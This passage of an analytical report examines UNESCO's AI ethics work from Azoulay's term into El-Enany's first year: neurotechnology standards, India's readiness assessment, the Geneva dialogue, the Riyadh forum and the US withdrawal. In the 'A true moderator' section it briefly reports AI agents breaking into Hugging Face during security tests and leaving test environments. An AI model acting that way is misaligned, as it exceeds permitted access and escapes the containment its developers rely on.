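Azoulay started this project and spoke for it, while Ramos ran it and did much of the work. Ramos led the department that built both assessments, wrote their forewords and took part in the closing ceremony in Slovenia. She also co-chaired the UN agencies' joint working group on AI, according to ITU's *AI Governance Day*. In a brochure on the Recommendation (UNESCO, 2023), she credited Azoulay's leadership and the member states' mandate, and said it had been an honour "to spearhead this effort." By the time the Thai report came out, Lidia Brito was acting head of the department. Ramos had become Mexico's candidate to succeed Azoulay, but withdrew before the vote.

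Ramos was often blunter than Azoulay. In the brochure she wrote that the Recommendation marked the end of self-regulation, and that a handful of firms in a few countries dominated AI, usually with mostly male teams that lacked the world's cultural diversity. Brito made a similar point in the Thai report, naming the United States and China.

Azoulay focused on bias, inequality between and within countries, and disinformation. In June 2024, when UNESCO published a report on AI and the Holocaust, she warned that AI could distort the facts of the genocide and feed antisemitism. Cultural diversity, which she had raised in 2018, remained a theme of UNESCO's work. She did not address loss of control, even in her reply to the pause letter or in her Bangkok speech two years later. She came closest to the subject in her 2019 talk in Paris.

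### The neurotechnology text

The last ethical standard of Azoulay's term concerned neurotechnology, meaning devices and methods that measure or alter brain and nervous system activity. Examples include headbands that track attention and implants that let paralysed people control a computer. AI can find patterns in brain signals that reveal something about a person's mental state. The Recommendation on AI already had a passage on brain-computer interfaces, and UNESCO's bioethics committee had been studying neurotechnology for years.

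Member states asked in 2023 for a draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, and Azoulay followed the same procedure as for the text on AI. The General Conference adopted the Recommendation in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in November 2025, days before she left office.

Under the new text, governments should treat neural data as sensitive, require informed consent for its use, and guard against employers using the technology to monitor workers. The text also advises against using the technology on children except for medical reasons. Companies were already selling headbands to consumers, but brain implants were still rare, so governments had more time to act than they had with chatbots. Like the Recommendation on AI, the text is not binding.

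## El-Enany's first year, November 2025 to December 2026

Khaled El-Enany is an Egyptologist who has taught at Helwan University in Egypt for more than thirty years. He ran two museums, then served as minister of antiquities and later of tourism and antiquities. He won the post of Director-General far more easily than Azoulay had. In the Executive Board's vote in October 2025, he received 55 votes and his closest rival, Firmin Edouard Matoko of the Republic of Congo, received two, as Samir reported in *El-Enany dreams of a UNESCO that unites, gives hope to every one* (2025). On 6 November the General Conference confirmed him in Samarkand with 172 of 174 ballots, according to Smedley (2025), writing for UNESCO's British website. He is the first Arab to lead the agency and the second African.

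### What he promised on AI

AI was a small part of El-Enany's campaign, whose slogan was "UNESCO for the People." In April 2025 he spent 90 minutes presenting his plans to the Board. He called for fair access to ethical science and technology, but he mainly argued that UNESCO should become less political. He said any proposals he made "must be neutral, grounded in technical expertise" (El-Aref, *A deserving candidate*, 2025).

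He was more specific in Seoul the next month. He wanted UNESCO to help guide global policy on AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology, and to provide ethical frameworks for technology, according to The Korea Times' *Egypt's candidate for UNESCO director-general pledges renewal through unity and innovation* (2025). He also wanted to use AI to protect heritage and fight disinformation. In his October interview with Samir, he said that UNESCO too often acts after a site is damaged, and that AI combined with satellites and early-warning systems could monitor the risks in real time. He also praised the Beijing Consensus of 2019 for its position that AI should empower teachers, and promised better digital access for speakers of minority languages.

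Much of this was about using AI in UNESCO's own work. El-Enany did not bring up loss of control in either interview, though neither was mainly about technology.

In his inaugural speech in Samarkand, El-Enany promised that UNESCO would continue to serve as an ethical compass for AI and neurotechnology, according to *M. Khaled El-Enany Takes Oath as Director-General*, KPI's repost of UNESCO's own report. That is hard to reconcile with his promise of neutrality. A neutral technical agency can help a government apply the Recommendation, but it will struggle to tell the same government publicly that its surveillance breaks paragraph 26.

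### India's readiness assessment

UNESCO and India's electronics ministry launched India's AI readiness assessment on 16 February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported it, and the law firm Ikigai Law worked on it with the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme to develop AI. They consulted more than 600 people over eighteen months, according to UNESCO (2026).

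The assessors estimated that India has about 16 percent of the world's AI talent and counted more than 86,000 AI patents filed there since 2010. They also noted progress on multilingual AI and digital public services. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* lists the main gaps as legal frameworks, coordination between national and regional authorities, and protection against growing inequality. The assessors warned that a poorly planned transition to AI could hurt India's many informal workers, who lack contracts or benefits.

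Outlook Business' *Tier II and III Cities Lag in AI Awareness* reported that smaller cities had yet to benefit fully from the new data centres and the government's computing schemes. The assessors recommended regular, mandatory AI training for civil servants, more courses in regional languages, and better protection for rural workers, especially women. They also named the institutions that should carry out the recommendations, which will make it easier to check later whether they were followed.

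The legal advice is weaker. After a year and a half of work, the assessors concluded that India needed a comprehensive analysis of the gaps in its laws, though readers might have expected the assessment to provide roughly that. Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, praised the report for turning ethical principles into guidance "without hampering innovation." A government that wants few new restrictions can comfortably accept advice to study the law further. Still, India trains a large share of the people who build AI, while most of the ministers UNESCO gathered in Paris in 2025 came from countries that buy it abroad.

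El-Enany probably did not attend the summit. Tim Curtis, who heads UNESCO's office for South Asia, represented the agency at the launch, and UNESCO did not list El-Enany among those present. Before the summit, Digital Watch's *Prominent United Nations leaders to attend AI Impact Summit 2026* named the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the head of the International Monetary Fund among the expected guests, but mentioned only "senior representatives" from UNESCO. These sources do not rule out a brief visit.

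### Beijing, the Vatican and the G7

On 12 May El-Enany met President Xi Jinping in Beijing. Xi called for closer cooperation with UNESCO on AI, open science and digital education. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with UNESCO Director General Khaled El-Enany* (2026), El-Enany replied that he looked forward to deepening cooperation on AI and to jointly carrying out "the four global initiatives", which are Xi's foreign policy programmes on development, security, civilisation and global governance. This is the Chinese government's wording, and El-Enany may have put it more cautiously. If the account is accurate, he went further than a neutral head of a UN agency needed to.

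During the same trip he gave an interview to China Media Group, the state broadcaster. CGTN reported him as saying that China's national education platform had helped hundreds of millions of young people to learn, and that other countries should hear about its experience. He also said that AI could widen access to education and adapt lessons to each pupil, but should support teachers, not replace them. UNESCO under Azoulay had taken the same position since the Beijing Consensus.

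On 5 June he had an audience with Pope Leo XIV, who has made AI one of his main subjects. El-Enany then discussed the opportunities and challenges of AI with the Vatican's senior diplomats, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with the Director General of UNESCO* (2026). The statement gives no details of what either side proposed.

El-Enany also wrote an essay in *G7 France* for the summit of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, at Évian in France. The essay is mostly about education, science and culture as foundations of peace, but near the beginning he wrote that AI "is reshaping access to knowledge." He asked G7 leaders to treat education, science and culture as strategic investments, to support cooperation between cultures in times of crisis, and to put the protection of children and young people, especially online, "at the heart of digital and AI governance."

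He had warned earlier in the essay that children were increasingly exposed to disinformation and harmful content. Child protection was also a sensible choice for the G7, which includes the United States, then about to leave UNESCO. It is one of the few aims of AI regulation that governments with very different views on technology can share. But he did not explain what protection would require, such as whether companies should verify users' ages or keep companion chatbots away from children.

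### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue as a recurring forum on AI governance in which every government has an equal seat. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, coordinated the secretariat, which also included two UN offices in New York. The secretariat prepares the meetings and does not decide what governments agree on, but coordinating it still gave UNESCO a more central role than it had at the AI summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul.

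UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists footage of El-Enany greeting Guterres on his arrival. In his statement for the opening, El-Enany called cultural and linguistic heritage humanity's greatest source of creativity and said "we must ensure Artificial Intelligence strengthens, rather than erodes this diversity." He argued that this was a reason for global governance, which had to protect all voices. Guterres sounded more alarmed and said the question was whether people would govern AI together "or let it govern us." Both statements appear in ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

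El-Enany's concern is partly practical. AI models usually work worse in languages with little training text, so speakers of those languages have to accept a poorer service or switch to a larger language. UNESCO's assessors had found this problem in Thailand's government AI tools. No other UN agency has a clearer mandate to deal with it, but most participants outside government had put a different problem first.

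The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions since January. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, institutions and equipment that a country needs for AI. UNESCO's readiness assessments address this priority. Most of the other groups put safety first. A week before the session, the UN's new scientific panel on AI had warned in its preliminary report that existing safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing abilities, which supports putting safety first.

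UNESCO had also helped to select that panel. It worked with ITU and the UN's technology office to review more than 2,600 candidates for 40 seats before the General Assembly appointed the members, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Members serve for three years, so UNESCO's role in selecting them may matter for longer than what El-Enany said in Geneva.

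The AI for Good Global Commission, a separate body linked to ITU, held its first meeting the same week. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, chair it, and ITU's *Commissioner — Khaled El-Enany* lists the Director-General as a member. Other members include Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm, according to IT Edge News' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good*. ITU (2026) reported that the commissioners called for urgent action on trust and equitable access. Membership gives El-Enany access to executives whom UNESCO cannot summon, but it carries the same risk of company influence as UNESCO's business council. Governments will continue the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

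### The Global Forum in Riyadh

UNESCO held its fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September. Saudi Arabia hosted it through its Data and AI Authority, the state body in charge of AI policy, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Delegations Arrive in Riyadh for UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* (2026).

In a statement a week earlier, El-Enany said that no country could govern AI alone and that the forum could help governance keep pace with innovation. He added that, five years after the Recommendation, more countries were turning its principles into policies, strategies and institutions. He also argued that ethics includes making sure that AI serves people and the public interest, as well as preventing damage. Qatar News Agency's *Ahead of Forum Kickoff, UNESCO Chief Says AI Governance Requires Combined Global* (2026) carried these remarks. Al Riyadh Daily's *UNESCO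 Director-General Values Partnership with Saudi Arabia* reported that he also welcomed the kingdom's efforts to advance ethical AI.

That praise is hard to accept in full. Human rights groups have criticised Saudi Arabia for years for spying on dissidents and imprisoning people over social media posts. The kingdom also accepted the Recommendation in 2021, including the sentence that rules out using AI for mass surveillance. UNESCO needs governments to host its forums, and governments rarely invite an agency that criticises them. Holding the forum in Riyadh may also have drawn officials who would not have travelled to hear a lecture. But El-Enany could have thanked his hosts without vouching for their ethics.

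The Deputy Director-General, Åsa Regnér, spoke for UNESCO at the opening ceremony on 15 September, whereas Azoulay had given the opening keynote in Bangkok herself. "AI is advancing at unprecedented speed, while governance struggles to keep pace," Regnér said, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). She also called for countries to participate more equally in governing AI. Abdullah Alghamdi, the president of the Saudi authority, said that countries should share common principles but adapt their policies to national priorities and cultural contexts. Such adaptation is uncontroversial when it means translating a school curriculum, but a government can also use it as an excuse to interpret "mass surveillance" in its own way.

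El-Enany was also scheduled that morning to give a ten-minute video message on reading and critical thinking in the age of AI, according to the programme of a Portuguese book industry conference, APEL's *Why Human Knowledge Still Matters* (2026).

More than 60 ministers and international representatives attended the forum. After a closed ministerial meeting there on 15 September, Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) issued a joint statement calling for stronger international cooperation. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026) reported that Regnér and Alghamdi chaired the meeting. Alghamdi also chairs ICAIRE's board, so he led or represented two of the three parties that issued the statement. The statement is therefore better read as an agreement between UNESCO and its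 host than as one among all the governments at the forum.

### "A true moderator"

El-Enany made his clearest remarks on the dangers of AI in an interview with the news agency AFP, published on 18 September in Noovo Info's *L’UNESCO peut être un «modérateur» dans le «débat global» sur l’IA* (2026). AFP called it his first interview with an international news organisation, though he had spoken to the Chinese broadcaster in May. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test, and Anthropic had disclosed similar break-ins by its own models.

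When asked about the dangers of AI, El-Enany agreed that it could get "out of control" if nobody intervened. He treated this as a current risk that called for action, whereas Azoulay in 2019 had treated loss of control mainly as a fear from films and novels.

He did not describe the action, however, and the phrase may refer either to systems that people can no longer correct or stop, or to an industry that grows faster than governments can regulate it. His next remarks fit the second meaning better. He called AI an extraordinary tool that people must govern in an ethical, inclusive and fair way, and he described the recent public exchange about its dangers as very positive. Ethical and inclusive rules would help regulate a fast-growing industry, but they would do little about an AI agent that leaves its test environment unless they also required developers to contain and test such systems.

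El-Enany proposed a role for UNESCO itself, which he believed was better placed than any other agency to become "a true moderator in this global debate," in the English version published in Arab News' *UNESCO can be ‘moderator’ in AI debate* (2026). He cited UNESCO's expertise and its ties with universities, civil society and the private sector. He also said that AI and science had accounted for more of his speeches, trips and conferences in his first ten months than any other subject. This was a considerable change for an Egyptologist who had campaigned largely on education and heritage.

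El-Enany also said that UNESCO must not stop at texts, and that it was working on the ground with more than 80 governments to prepare them for AI. This suggests growth since June 2025, when UNESCO counted more than 70 countries taking part in readiness assessments, although the two figures may not measure the same thing. He added that UNESCO's leadership talked directly with the largest AI companies, but he named none of them and did not mention any commitment they had made. Most of the leading developers had stayed out of UNESCO's 2024 pledge, so even regular conversation with them would be progress.

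El-Enany said he had noticed in his talks with member states that every country wants AI but not every country takes part in making it. Azoulay had made much the same point about Africa in 2018. This disparity is also the best reason to want UNESCO as a moderator, since most of the countries that only buy AI have only the Global Dialogue as another place to question those that build it.

A moderator needs the main parties to take part, and the United States was leaving UNESCO. The role also differs from that of the ethical compass in El-Enany's inaugural speech. A moderator gives everyone a hearing and withholds his own opinion, which suits El-Enany's campaign promise of neutrality. But UNESCO's member states have asked the agency to promote the Recommendation, which is not neutral because it rules out some uses of AI altogether.

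### Pope Leo XIV at UNESCO

In December 2025, a few weeks after taking office, El-Enany invited Pope Leo to visit. In May 2026 Leo published an encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, calling for "disarming" AI to keep it from dominating people. El-Enany told AFP that the Pope was an "indispensable partner" and that the visit would begin a solid partnership to protect human dignity during what he called an industrial revolution.

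Leo came to UNESCO's headquarters on 25 September, the first pope to do so since 1980. El-Enany welcomed him and met him briefly in private before the speeches. The Pope told the diplomats and young people in the audience that the world now attributes intelligence to computers while "we struggle to recognize the inalienable dignity of human persons," according to Arocho Esteves in *At UNESCO, pope laments paradox of celebrating AI while human dignity ‘discarded’* (2026). He said people judge one another by efficiency and discard those they no longer consider productive. This is close to Azoulay's view that the harm begins with human choices.

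For UNESCO, the visit was at least as much about its own standing. Its communications director, Matthieu Guével, called it a "strong message of support for multilateralism" and for UNESCO in particular, according to The Tablet's *Pope’s visit will be ‘crucial moment’ for AI policy, says Unesco* (2026). El-Enany told AFP it was a political message in defence of countries working together. The Vatican is a non-voting observer at UNESCO, so the Pope could lend the agency moral authority but not help it pass or enforce anything.

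### The American departure

The United States leaves UNESCO on 31 December 2026, along with one other member state. The Trump administration accuses the agency of bias against Israel and of promoting divisive social and cultural causes. El-Enany appealed for unity when he took over, but he did not persuade the administration to stay. The Observer took the title of *We Need a United UNESCO, Not a Divided One* from that appeal.

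The financial loss is smaller than it would once have been. When the administration announced its decision in July 2025, Azoulay said that the American contribution was 8 percent of UNESCO's total budget and that she was not considering layoffs. During his campaign, El-Enany told The Korea Times that he would seek more money from philanthropists, companies, governments and international donors. He also mentioned debt swaps, in which a creditor cancels part of a country's debt and the country spends the money on development instead.

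The effect on UNESCO's AI work will probably be limited at first, because outside donors have paid for most of the readiness assessments. But the assessments also depend on UNESCO's own staff, so a cut to the general budget could still affect that work. The political loss is harder to replace, because once the United States leaves, it will no longer have to report to UNESCO on how it applies the Recommendation, and it is home to most of the large AI companies that El-Enany wants to bring into the debate.
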